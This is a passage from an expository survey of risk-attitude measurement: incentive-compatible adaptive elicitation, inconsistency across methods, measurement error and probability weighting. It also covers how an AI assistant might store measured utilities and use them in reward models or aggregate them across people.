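Adaptive budgets can also reward lies. In an example from Echenique and Prasad, an experimenter asks a person to bet on two events to learn how likely she thinks each one is, and changes the prices of the bets after her first choice. Suppose she believes the second event has a 70% chance, values each pound equally and has £10 to spend. At equal prices, her honest choice is to bet everything on the second event. The experimenter then doubles its relative price to find out how strong her belief is. If she instead bets everything on the first event, the second becomes cheaper for her next choice. If one of her two choices is picked at random for payment, she earns £6.13 on average by being honest and £6.75 by lying.

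With n possible events, the obvious method is to search for each event's probability separately, which takes about n·log(n/ε) questions. But if the last answer determines the payment, respondents can claim to be nearly certain of the last event and collect a large guaranteed sum. This lie benefits them whatever they believe, so the experimenter can't infer their true beliefs from their answers.

Echenique and Prasad's main result is a method that avoids this problem. It uses the spherical scoring rule, which pays a forecaster her reported probability for the event that happens, divided by the square root of the sum of all her squared probabilities. The method works as follows:

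1. The computer keeps a set of all the beliefs that are consistent with the answers so far.
2. It selects two beliefs from this set, using a randomly chosen direction, and offers the respondent the two bets that the spherical rule assigns to them.
3. It removes the beliefs that her choice rules out, and repeats the process.
4. After the last question, the experimenter pays the bet she chose in that question.

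If a respondent lies, the computer offers her bets that suit beliefs she doesn't hold, and by the last question both bets are poor by her own estimate. If she tells the truth, both final bets are close to the best one the rule could give her.

The number of questions is at most proportional to

n^(3/2)·log n·max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ))

With high probability, the estimate of a truthful person's beliefs is then within ε of the truth, and no strategy gains her more than τ. The distance between two sets of beliefs is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Echenique and Prasad say that this exceeds the obvious method only by "subpolynomial factors". That is true of the accuracy ε, but the extra factor for the number of events, n, is √n·log n, which is considerable for a long list.

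The result applies to beliefs and assumes that people value money at face value, so it can't simply replace an interview about risk. Echenique and Prasad prove that a slower method works for a broad class of other preferences. For each possible type of person, the interviewer finds the option on a sphere that this type would like best. The respondent then compares these options, one at a time, with her current favourite. The respondent never gains by lying, but the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of quantities to measure.

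### An envelope sealed before the interview

Johnson and colleagues choose the paid question before the interview begins, which removes respondents' incentive to steer later questions through their earlier answers. In their method, Prince, each respondent draws a sealed envelope containing one complete choice, such as one between a mug and €4. She keeps the envelope closed during the interview, and the experimenters describe her answers as instructions for the choice inside it. At the end, they open it and give her the option that her instructions imply.

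Maya's envelope might contain a choice between two coin tosses, one paying £36 or £9 and the other paying £70 or £1. Overstating her first answer in the trade-off method would still lead to questions about gambles with higher payoffs, but it would no longer raise the payoffs in her envelope. The lie could only cause the experimenter to give her the gamble she liked less.

The designer has to prepare the envelopes before knowing which questions will come up. If a respondent's instructions don't settle the choice in her envelope, she makes it on the spot. A lie therefore does her no harm if it only moves the interview away from the choice in the envelope. Respondents also have no reason to take a question seriously unless they believe it might be the one in the envelope. Answers in the trade-off method can become very large, so Johnson and colleagues told participants that one possible outcome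 was above €3,000.

They tried Prince in four experiments with students. In the first, 30 people received a university mug, priced at €5.95 on campus, and named the amount for which they would give it up, which averaged €4.99. In the second, with 80 participants, those who had not first received a mug valued it at €3.19 when they named an amount and €3.61 when they filled in a price list. This difference was not significant, and the two methods gave almost identical averages for chocolate. Only one of the 119 price lists contained a switch in the wrong direction, whereas about 10% of people typically make such a switch in similar studies.

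In the second experiment's test for preference reversals, only 11% of participants chose the likely small prize while putting a higher value on the unlikely large one, and 7% did the opposite. The difference between these two rates could be due to chance. Most earlier studies had found the first pattern in large majorities of participants, so this result is some evidence that the way experimenters ask for prices contributes to preference reversals.

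The third experiment used the trade-off method with 80 participants. The experimenters opened the envelopes of nine randomly selected people and paid them. The participants' instructions settled the choice in eight cases, and the ninth person chose on the spot. More curves were concave than convex, but the median ρ was only 0.04, compared with the 0.48 that Choi and colleagues found with budgets. Johnson and colleagues attribute their low figure to the trade-off method's separation of the curvature of utility from people's treatment of probabilities.

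Another 54 people answered the same questions hypothetically, and their answers were noisier. No group answered for money under the usual adaptive scheme, in which people could have earned more by answering falsely, so the experiment shows that Prince works with adaptive questions but not how much it prevents people from giving false answers to influence later questions. Johnson and colleagues had also asked roughly twenty graduate students to look for weaknesses in the procedure, who found none.

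The fourth experiment compared Prince with ordinary random problem selection, but it used fixed questions, so it didn't test steering either. In one problem, which participants saw twice, the layout hid that one lottery was plainly better than the other. The 24 people under random selection chose the worse lottery 1.42 times on average, compared with once for the 26 people under Prince.

The researchers also repeated five choices from an experiment by Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt, in which some participants had faced only one question. The overall distance from the share of safe choices in those single-question groups was 33 percentage points for Prince and 60 for random selection. But in the original experiment, three versions of random selection had distances of only 39 to 42 points, so part of Prince's advantage may be due to chance.

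### What recent adaptive experiments assume

Several adaptive experiments have kept random problem selection and relied on algorithms that participants couldn't understand well enough to exploit. Johnson and colleagues accept that this makes it practically impossible for participants to steer later questions, but object that participants can't confirm for themselves that honesty is in their interest. The protection also weakens if participants can use software to work out the best answers.

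*Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations* (Bertani, Boukhatem and colleagues, 2020, revised 2025), published in *Management Science*, describes a procedure for measuring how people weight probabilities. After each answer, the computer calculates the highest and lowest curves still consistent with the person's choices, then asks about the point where they are furthest apart. According to the abstract, the procedure predicted the new choices of a representative online sample better than its alternatives did.

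In the laboratory experiment, 71 participants chose between sure sums and lotteries that paid either €120 or €10. Eight of them received a bonus, averaging €107, based on one of their choices selected at random. The instructions asked participants to answer as honestly as possible but did not explain how their answers determined the next question. The researchers repeated one question at the end to check consistency. This can detect careless answers, but not a participant who consistently chooses answers to influence later questions.

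Bertani and colleagues also simulated 10,000 respondents in each of 28 conditions to test how mistakes affected the procedure's results. Extra questions helped in some conditions, but respondents could answer those wrongly too. The simulated mistakes were random, not attempts to win more money.

Another 60 people took part online and began with the trade-off method. This time the researchers used random payment with a chain of questions that participants could influence. The average ρ was −0.07, which is in the direction that steering would produce but not significantly different from zero. Participants also had little to gain from lying. Each link in the chain had at most five choices, which limited how far they could raise the next prize. Only two of the 60 participants received bonuses, and the larger prize in a question had a one-in-three chance. A lie that raised that prize by $5 was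 therefore worth less than six cents on average, even if that question was certain to be the one used for any bonus.

*I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) compares people's attitudes to risk when choosing for themselves and for someone else, and also bases later questions on participants' first answers. The researchers first use a price list to find the point at which a participant is indifferent between a sure sum and a lottery for herself, then use that point to set the other person's prizes in later questions. Agranov and colleagues describe their core questions as incentive compatible. This is true of each price list on its own, but a participant who foresees the link could use her first answer to change the later prizes.

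These studies therefore leave it unclear how often people steer adaptive interviews. A direct test would give two groups the same adaptive questions and explain to both how the questions depend on their answers. One group would be paid for a question drawn from their own interview, and the other for the choice in a sealed envelope. If people steer, the first group should give higher early answers than the second when the interview uses the trade-off method.

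## How consistent people's sincere answers are

Payments can give Maya a reason to report her risk attitude truthfully, but they cannot ensure that she has a single attitude to report. If she does, her honest answers should give roughly the same ρ whichever procedure the interviewer uses. Economists and psychologists have tested the same people with several procedures, and the results agree much less than the theory implies.

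### The same people, measured in several ways

Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, gave 1,507 people six tasks that paid real money. The tasks included Holt and Laury's price list, a game in which each puff of air into a balloon earns money until the balloon bursts, and a card game in which turning over more cards raises both the possible winnings and the risk of a loss. Nobody was risk seeking in the balloon game, compared with 24% of people in the price list and 79% in the card game. Only 13% of participants were risk averse in all six tasks. When the researchers randomly shuffled the results among participants, the figure was still 9%.

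People's ranks, like their absolute levels, varied between tasks, so the boldest person in one task was not reliably among the boldest in the others. The rank correlations between pairs of tasks ranged only from 0.06 to 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.5 as the minimum for two measures that are meant to capture the same thing.

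Zhou and Hey asked fewer people far more questions. Their 96 subjects completed four kinds of task: price lists, separate choices between two gambles, Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) problems and budget divisions. The researchers then fitted a utility curve to each subject's answers in each kind of task, and compared the results for the 76 subjects for whom every fit worked.

| Method | Problems per subject | Median ρ under expected utility | Median ρ allowing for weighted probabilities |
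|---|---|---|---|
| Price lists | 48 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| BDM procedure | 54 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Separate choices | 80 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Budget divisions | 81 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

An assistant choosing between £40 and a coin toss for £100 would take the toss if it used the price-list median of 0.17, because the £40 becomes preferable only above 0.24. It would take the £40 if it used the expected utility median from any other method.

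Correlations between methods ranged from 0.04 to 0.51. The lowest was between price lists and separate choices, although both ask people to choose between two options. When Zhou and Hey kept the method and changed only the theory, from expected utility to one with weighted probabilities, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.92. The choice of method therefore mattered more than the choice of theory. Zhou and Hey suggest that budget divisions make people look especially cautious because people see on the screen what they would get in each state and try to avoid a large difference.

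Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students four tasks and calculated the range of ρ that each answer implied. On average, a student's ranges overlapped in 2.8 of the six pairs of tasks. Simulated students who chose at random averaged 1.3 overlaps. Simulated students whose four answers were drawn independently from the real distribution of answers had a similar number of overlaps to the real students.

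After each task, the students also rated how risky their choice was, and on average they gave lower ratings in the tasks where their choices implied a higher ρ. Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that the students knew they were taking different risks in different tasks, so it may be wrong to call their behaviour inconsistent. The ratings are good evidence that the students noticed how much risk they took, but it is less clear that they would have defended the differences if someone had pointed them out. An assistant would still have to decide which of the four attitudes to apply.

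### How measurement error lowers a correlation

Some of the disagreement is noise. Suppose each measured ρ is a person's true value plus a random error. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation between people that comes from real differences, so a measure without error has a reliability of 1. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

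Two tasks that measure exactly the same attitude, each with a reliability of 0.3, will therefore show a correlation of only 0.3. Repeating each task and averaging the answers cancels some of the error. If one measurement has reliability R, the average of k measurements has reliability:

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

The table shows what repetition recovers when R is 0.3 for both tasks.

| Repetitions of each task | Reliability | Observed correlation if the true one is 1 | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.5 |
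|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

A single low correlation could mean either that the tasks are noisy or that they measure different things, and repeating the tasks helps to tell these apart.

Individual answers seem to be noisy. *Within-Subject Intra- and Inter-Method Consistency of Two Experimental Risk Attitude Elicitation Methods* describes an experiment in which subjects made the same nine choices between lotteries twice, alternating with budget decisions. The results were consistent for the group as a whole but far from consistent for individuals. Crosetto and Filippin (2016), in *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods*, used simulations to estimate how much disagreement between tasks their mechanics alone would produce. The mechanics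 explained part of the disagreement, but the differences in their own experiment were larger than the simulated ones.

Pedroni and colleagues also found a similar pattern after correcting for measurement error. Noise is even less likely to explain the correlation of 0.04 between price lists and separate choices. For noise alone to produce it, both measures would need a reliability of about 0.04, which is implausible for measures based on 48 lists and 80 choices. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 76 subjects, but a true correlation much above 0.26 would be surprising.

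Repetition removes only the errors that change from one question to the next. If price lists always make Maya look bolder than she is, fifty lists will give a very precise estimate that still overstates her willingness to take risks.

### Misunderstood procedures and the effect of practice

Timothy Cason and Charles Plott tested directly for misunderstanding in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (2014). They gave people a card redeemable for $2 and asked them to name a selling price under the BDM procedure. Only about one in six named the correct price, $2, on the first attempt. Many answered as if they would receive the price they named. An economist who did not know the card's value might have mistaken these answers for a real preference, such as attachment to something one already owns. If the card had been a gamble, the same mistake would have looked like an attitude to risk.

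Letting people practise might help. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 economics students complete two kinds of task, practise each for 24 unpaid rounds with a twenty-sided die, and then complete them again. In one task, students picked a gamble from a menu of five or six. The other was a price list with ten or twenty rows. A quarter of the students completed only one of their two tasks correctly.

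Average choices in the price lists hardly changed after practice. But students who misrecorded their results while practising with a price list were more likely to become more risk averse, which was not true of the menus. Caferra and colleagues suggest that people choose differently when they do not fully understand a complicated task. This is only a correlation, and students who make mistakes may differ from the others in other ways. Still, if confusion tends to make people look cautious, an assistant could take the fewest chances for the users who found its questions hardest.

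An interviewer can guard against this by including a question with a known right answer, such as the $2 card. A user who gets it wrong needs a simpler procedure, because a higher prize will not help someone who misunderstands the rules.

### Real and hypothetical stakes

An interviewer can pay £100 prizes but not £100,000 ones, so questions about large sums usually have to be hypothetical. In Holt and Laury's 2002 experiment, larger real prizes made subjects more cautious, but with large hypothetical prizes they took about as much risk as with small real ones.

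Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected in 2005 that Holt and Laury's subjects had always completed the list with small real prizes before the one with large real prizes, so some of the extra caution could have come from answering a second time. They found in their own experiment that order did matter, but that larger prizes made people more cautious even without the order effect. Holt and Laury then collected new data that avoided the order effect. People again became more risk averse when real prizes were larger, but not when hypothetical prizes were.

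After the dispute, the estimated effect of high stakes was smaller but still present. Hypothetical questions can still be useful for small sums, where real payment seems to matter less. For large sums, they probably make people look bolder than they would be with real money, and an assistant that relied on their answers could take too many risks with a user's savings.

### Stability over time and behaviour outside the laboratory

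An assistant may keep using an answer for years, so it matters how stable the answer is. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.8 as a good correlation between two uses of the same measure, usually one or two weeks apart. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 respondents. People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, and their reports of how often they did risky things, were more stable over time than their behaviour in tasks. This pattern varied with the kind of risk and with age. Agreement between the different measures was low.

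Unpaid answers turned out to be more stable than paid ones, which is some evidence against the view that payment makes answers more trustworthy. But a stable answer can still be wrong, since someone may describe herself as adventurous for decades without ever doing anything risky.

A better test is whether a measure predicts what people do elsewhere. According to IZA World of Labor, self-ratings from 0 to 10 correlate with self-reported behaviour in many areas of life and with choices in paid tasks. But a person's self-image may influence both her rating and the behaviour she reports, so the correlation between them may partly reflect self-image rather than what she does. The balloon game and similar tasks correlate with risk-taking in health and recreation, but may be worse at predicting financial decisions. A task framed as an investment is more likely to correlate with real investing,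 partly because of the framing. The review's example is someone who invests conservatively but enjoys risky sports, and it is hard to see how one number could describe this person's attitude to risk.

An assistant also can't calculate with self-ratings, because they have no units. If Maya rates herself 4 out of 10, the assistant still does not know whether she would take £40 or the toss. Financial firms face the same problem with client questionnaires. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2024) describes the answers as difficult to extend beyond the situations in the questions. A designer could use the rating to check an estimate based on a person's choices, and ask further questions if one suggests that the person avoids risk and the other that they seek it.

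### When a distorted view of odds looks like curvature

As Omar's answers showed, a ρ estimated from gambles also depends on how people treat probabilities. In theories with probability weighting, a person values a chance p of a prize at w(p) times the prize's utility, and Omar's w(p) is p². Zhou and Hey used a more common form:

w(p) = p^g / [p^g + (1 − p)^g]^(1/g)

If g is 1, the person takes probabilities at face value. If g is 0.65, close to the median they found with price lists, she overweights small chances and underweights large ones. Suppose such a person values money at face value, so that her true ρ is 0. An interviewer who assumes expected utility will infer a different ρ from each gamble:

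| Chance of £100 | Weight she gives it | Her certainty equivalent | Inferred ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | £17.87 | −0.34 |
| 50% | 0.44 | £43.88 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.75 | £74.55 | 0.64 |

She looks risk seeking when the chance of winning is low and very cautious when it is high, although her utility curve is straight. Averaging her three ρ values would give about 0.15, which describes only her coin-toss choice well.

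When the analyst also estimates g, as in the last column of the table of Zhou and Hey's results, the median ρ from price lists falls from 0.17 to 0.00, so most of the caution in those answers could reflect how people treated the odds. Estimates of g are no more consistent than those of ρ. With power utility, the correlations between methods ranged from 0.02 to 0.22. For three of their tasks, Pedroni and colleagues fitted a theory that includes probability weighting and treats losses separately, and each person's estimates were almost unrelated from one task to another. More flexible theories can describe a person's answers within one method more accurately without making them agree with her answers under other methods.

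### Testing for concavity without a formula

All these estimates assume a particular formula for utility. Goeree and García-Pola avoided this by using a classic result about risk aversion: anyone with a concave utility curve prefers a gamble to a more spread-out version with the same average. They used prizes of $1, $16, $21 and $38.50 and offered two ways to spread out a gamble:

1. Replace each chance of $16 with a 1/4 chance of $1 and a 3/4 chance of $21.
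2. Replace each chance of $21 with a 7/9 chance of $16 and a 2/9 chance of $38.50.

Both changes leave the average payment the same, so a person with concave utility should reject both. Someone who maximizes expected utility should also give the same pair of answers whatever the original odds, because the comparison depends only on the utilities of the prizes.

The 72 subjects answered both questions for six sets of odds. They rejected both changes only 29.6% of the time, compared with the 25% that random answers would give. The most common pattern, at 36.3%, was to reject the first and accept the second. Only two subjects gave the same pair of answers all six times, and only one of those pairs fitted a concave curve. But when the same people completed Holt and Laury's list, 69.4% made at least five safe choices, which economists usually interpret as risk aversion.

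The same person can produce both results. Suppose her utility is 0 for $1, 0.70 for $16, 0.75 for $21 and 1 for $38.50, with $16 and $21 close together because she sees little difference between them. In the price list, she takes the safer option in the first seven rows, which gives a ρ between 0.64 and 0.93 under the power formula. Yet she would exchange a certain $21 for a 7/9 chance of $16 and a 2/9 chance of $38.50, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the $21. The power formula cannot represent her utility curve, which is steep at both ends and flat in the middle.

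The finding that only two subjects were consistent is weaker evidence against expected utility than it seems. If people who follow the theory made a mistake in one choice out of five, only about 7% of them, or five of the 72, would give matching answers in all six cases. Mistakes also cost subjects little. In one case, a person with Maya's √x would lose only about five cents by accepting the second change, even if the experimenters paid out that choice. But if everyone's curve were concave, random mistakes alone would not make rejecting only the first change more common than rejecting both. A price list is therefore better evidence of how someone will make similar choices than of the shape of their utility curve.

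### People with no single risk attitude

Some people give different answers because they have not made up their minds. The completeness condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rules this out, although von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that it might be unrealistic. Without this condition, a set of utility functions represents a person's preferences, and she definitely prefers one gamble to another only if every function in the set ranks the first gamble higher. If Maya's ρ could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, she definitely prefers the toss to £25 but is undecided between the toss and £40.

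An interviewer could try to pay her for reporting this range. Suppose a toss pays £60 or £40, and the alternatives are various sure sums of £50 or less. The scheme has three steps:

1. For each sure sum, Maya reports the chance α that she will choose the toss if she gets that offer later.
2. The interviewer draws one of the sure sums at random and waits for 15 or 30 minutes.
3. Maya chooses between that sum and the toss. She pays a fee of £10 × (1 − α)² if she takes the toss and £10 × α² if she takes the sure sum.

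If she is certain that she will take the toss, she reports 1 and pays nothing, and if she is certain that she will not, she reports 0 and again pays nothing. Otherwise, let λ be the true chance that she will take the toss. Her expected fee is:

£10 × [λ(1 − α)² + (1 − λ)α²]

This is lowest at α = λ, for the same reason that the Brier score rewards honest forecasts. She is undecided over the range of sums for which she reports a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers show which way she leans.

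Maya can do better with a dishonest report because she controls the event she is forecasting. Suppose she is equally likely to feel like someone with a ρ of 0.3, to whom the toss is worth £49.70, or someone with a ρ of 0.7, to whom it is worth £49.29. If she is offered a sure sum of £49.50, her honest report is a 50% chance of taking the toss, which costs her £2.50 whatever she chooses. If she reports 100% and takes the toss regardless of how she feels, she pays no fee and loses at most 21p by making the wrong choice. According to the published argument for the scheme, honesty is approximately optimal at small stakes, but the argument relies on a condition that only rules out gains from small changes in the report. Small stakes make the problem worse, because the fees shrink in proportion to the size of the toss while the benefit of deciding later shrinks roughly with its square.

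Lowering the maximum fee from £10 to 20p would help. Maya's honest report would cost her 5p, while committing to the toss in advance would cost about 10p on average. But reporting 60% instead of 50% would cost her only a fifth of a penny more, so she would have little reason to think carefully about the number. An interviewer may learn as much by offering her the same choice on several occasions and counting how often she takes the toss.

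### What an assistant should store

An assistant should therefore store the error of its estimate of ρ along with the estimate, because the same estimate can justify different actions depending on its error. Suppose the estimates for two users are 0.33 and 0.50, each with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the user's ρ is above 0.24 is about 73% for the first and 96% for the second. The assistant could reasonably take the £40 for the second user, but it should probably ask the first. If a user is undecided, the assistant should also store a range for ρ, separately from the error, because more questions will reduce the error but may not resolve her indecision.

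The record should also include the method, because the standard error covers only the noise within one method. In the York experiment, the median ρ varied from 0.17 to 1.05 between methods, far more than most standard errors would suggest. If the assistant knows that an estimate came from budget divisions, it can assume that a price list would probably have given a lower one. It should also keep the original answers, so that a later analyst can fit a different formula or allow for probability weighting.

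The third item is the domain, including the size of the stakes, the odds and whether the prizes were real. An estimate from real £15 prizes helps predict someone's choices about small purchases, but is much less useful for a pension or a climbing holiday. Zhou and Hey recommend measuring risk attitudes in the same decision problem in which the researcher will use them. To follow this advice, an assistant that handles financial offers would ask Maya about the kind of offers she receives, at the usual odds and amounts, and ask again when it encounters a different kind.

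## Putting a measured risk attitude into an AI system's objective

When the outcomes are sums of money, an assistant that has stored Maya's ρ can choose the option with the highest expected utility. Few AI systems get their objectives this way. Developers more often collect people's judgements of which of two outcomes is better, and these judgements can contain no information about their risk attitudes.

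### What ordinary comparisons leave out

Suppose Leo values money as he values server time, so that £x is worth x² to him. He and Maya both take the larger of two sure sums, so a system that learned only from such choices could not tell them apart. But Maya prefers £40 to the coin toss for £100, while Leo prefers the toss, because it is worth ½ × 10,000 = 5,000 to him and the £40 is worth 1,600.

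Many developers use comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives each possible output a score, and then train the AI system to produce outputs with high scores. People's comparisons are noisy, and the reward model uses the noise to estimate how far apart two outputs are. The usual formula, which Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, apply to gambles, is:

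chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[u(A) − u(B)]))

β measures how sensitive choices are to differences in utility. Under the formula, the log odds of choosing A are β times the difference in utility. Suppose the holidaymaker from the von Neumann–Morgenstern example picks Bangkok over Amsterdam 73% of the time and Cardiff over Bangkok 95% of the time. The log odds are about 1 and 3, so a reward model would place Bangkok a quarter of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. But she told the interviewer that she values Bangkok as much as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. She may waver between Amsterdam and Bangkok simply because they are hard to compare. An assistant that relied on the reward model would give up a certain trip to Bangkok for an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, though she would much rather keep Bangkok.

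The problem is clearer with money. Nearly everyone picks £41 over £40 every time, which under the formula would mean an enormous difference in utility. So even when the formula fits a person's comparisons well, we are only assuming that how reliably she chooses between two sure outcomes measures her utility.

Inferring utilities from choices between gambles depends less on that assumption. If Maya takes the toss half the time when the alternative is £25, the formula gives the two options equal utility whatever β is. The designer learns her utilities from the odds and amounts at which she is indifferent, and the noise only makes these harder to find.

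### Learning the attitude from behaviour

A system could also learn people's risk attitudes by watching what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's objective from her behaviour, but most versions assume she is risk neutral. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person collects rewards over several steps and chooses the plan that maximises the expected utility of the total. The rewards represent her task, and the curvature of the utility function represents her attitude to risk.

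When each plan has a certain outcome, the utility function provably has no effect on behaviour, because every increasing function ranks the plan with the largest total highest. A system could watch Maya and Leo in such an environment for years without learning which of them was cautious.

When outcomes are uncertain, a person's choices can depend on what they have already earned. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a choice between €50 for sure and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the sure €50 if they have earned nothing so far, and to gamble if they already have €1,000. Maya's utility function, √x, produces this pattern if the gamble has even odds. With nothing earned, the sure €50 is worth 7.07 to her and the gamble 6.12. With €1,000 already earned, the gamble is worth 32.77 and the safe choice 32.40. A method that ignores past earnings would record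 these as different choices in the same situation and might treat one as a mistake.

Observing a person in one environment usually leaves many utility functions possible, and some of those predict the wrong behaviour once the odds or the rewards change. Observing them in several environments narrows the range. If Maya chooses a sure £40 over the toss, her ρ is above 0.24. If she then chooses the toss over a sure £20, her ρ is also below 0.57.

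Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer already knows the rewards and that the person chooses optimally. In ordinary life, the observer is uncertain about the rewards too. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two travellers, Pat and Matt, who hate waiting at airports equally and hate missing flights equally, but Pat arrives three hours early and Matt one hour. An observer who did not know these dislikes could explain Pat's behaviour just as well by a tolerance for airports as by an aversion to risk. Asking people about gambles with stated prizes and odds avoids this ambiguity, which is a good reason to do so in addition to observing their behaviour.

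### From gambles over lives to utilities

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) turned people's answers into a number that a government or an AI system could try to raise. They recruited 300 people in the UK, with quotas for age, sex and political party, and analysed data from 297.

The participants read descriptions of five lives, A to E. Person A loves a well-paid job, sees a lot of family and friends, and plays sport almost every day. Person E is physically unable to work and always lonely. On the usual 0 to 10 scale of life satisfaction, the median ratings for A to E were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

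Participants then chose between one of these lives for certain and a gamble on a better or a worse one. In the personal version, this was a medical decision about themselves. In the societal version, they chose between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that made some people better off and others worse off, without knowing which group they would be in. Each version had four linked gambles. In the lowest, participants chose between life E for certain and a gamble on life D or death.

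The chance of the worse outcome started at one in two. Whenever a participant refused, it fell, first to one in five, then one in ten, one in a hundred, and so on down to one in a million. Cooper and colleagues took the point of indifference, p, to lie midway on a logarithmic scale between the highest chance a person accepted and the lowest she refused. Her utilities then satisfy:

U(certain) = p × U(worse) + (1 − p) × U(better)

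They measured aversion by the ratio of the possible loss of utility to the possible gain:

λ = [U(certain) − U(worse)] / [U(better) − U(certain)]

Combining the two equations gives λ = (1 − p)/p, so every possible answer corresponds to a fixed value of λ:

| Highest chance accepted | Lowest chance refused | p | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | none | 0.71 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 0.14 | 6.1 |
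| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.03 | 30.6 |

The median λ was 2.2 in every personal gamble. In the societal gambles it was 6.1 when everyone survived and 30.6 when some people could die. The typical participant would therefore accept a one-in-five chance of a worse life for herself but only a one-in-ten chance for society. When λ was averaged over each person's gambles without death, the median was 2.2 for the personal gambles and 4.0 for the societal ones. By this measure, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to societal inequality, and neither attitude was related to their politics.

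These figures are rough because the steps between the odds are wide. A λ of 1 means neutrality, but no row of the table gives that value. An exactly neutral person would be indifferent at the first question, but whether she answered yes or no, she would be classed as either risk seeking or risk averse.

Linking the gambles gives a whole curve. Suppose one person gave the median answer every time. If E is set at 0 and A at 1, her utilities for the five lives are:

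| Life | Median rating | Utility, personal choices | Utility, societal choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| C | 6 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| B | 8 | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 |

An AI system that maximised average life satisfaction would give the step from E to D the same weight as the step from B to A. With the personal curve, it would give the step from E to D about ten times the weight of the step from B to A, and with the societal curve, more than two hundred times.

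Choosing which curve such a system should use is harder. Answers to the societal question combine a dislike of unequal outcomes with extra caution when other people bear the risk, and do not separate the two. Some participants also refused every societal gamble that involved death, even when the chance of death was one in a million. A system with their utilities would reject any policy that added the slightest risk of death, however much good it did. Cooper and colleagues therefore re-estimated the utilities of the five lives without those gambles.

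### Adding up different people's utilities

Since the zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, adding up raw utilities would give the most weight to whoever happened to have the largest numbers. Cooper and colleagues put everyone on a common scale by choosing a reference distribution of outcomes and dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation across it:

normalised utility = [u(x) − average of u] / standard deviation of u

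They used the actual distribution of life satisfaction in the UK as the reference. On an interpretation they take from the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, this gives everybody's curve equal voting power.

The result depends on the reference distribution. Suppose an assistant has to choose either £40 or the toss for both Maya and Leo, and each will receive whatever it wins. If the reference is an even chance of £0 or £100, the standard deviation is 5 for Maya and 5,000 for Leo. After dividing by these, Maya prefers the £40 by 0.26 and Leo prefers the toss by 0.68, so the assistant takes the toss. If the reference is an even chance of £81 or £100, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 1,720. Maya now prefers the £40 by 2.6 and Leo prefers the toss by 2.0, so the assistant takes the £40, even though neither of them has changed their mind. The choice changes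 because Maya's curve is nearly flat between £81 and £100, and dividing by its small variation there magnifies her preferences everywhere else.

Something similar happens with the UK data, where 94% of people report a life satisfaction of 5 or more. Most people's curves are flat in that range, and Cooper and colleagues note that the typical person's "vote" goes mainly towards avoiding the lowest levels.

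To show the effect on a national statistic, they calculated the certainty equivalent for a country, which is the level of life satisfaction that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. The ordinary average was 7.45.

| Method | Personal choices | Societal choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the normalised curves | 6.99 | 6.53 |
| Median curve | 6.80 | 5.69 |

The largest reduction, 1.76 points, is what a typical participant might give up on average so that everyone was equally satisfied. The mean accounts for how strongly each person prefers one level to another, while the median ignores this but depends less on the reference distribution. Cooper and colleagues recommend comparing policies by their average normalised utility rather than by these converted figures, because small changes in the data can change the converted figures a lot. An AI system's objective would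 also use that average.

People who overweight small chances would look more cautious than their utilities justify, so Cooper and colleagues repeated the calculation with a weighting function from a 1999 experiment. For the experiment's median participant, the function gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of about 0.002, which is 2,000 times too large. This shrank the reductions from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74 points. With the most extreme participant's weights, no reduction exceeded 0.36 points. These results are extrapolations, because Cooper and colleagues found no measurements of such weights for chances below 1%. Still, they suggest that overweighting small chances could account for more than half of the largest reduction.

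The designer must then decide whether that part belongs in the objective. Removing it treats the public's caution as an error, and Cooper and colleagues think it is bold to claim that a statistical model knows voters' preferences better than the voters do. Leaving it in could make a system sacrifice a great deal to avoid remote dangers. Cooper and colleagues recommend that, at least for now, any system that needs such utilities should operate only under human supervision.

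### Outcomes that nobody can pay out

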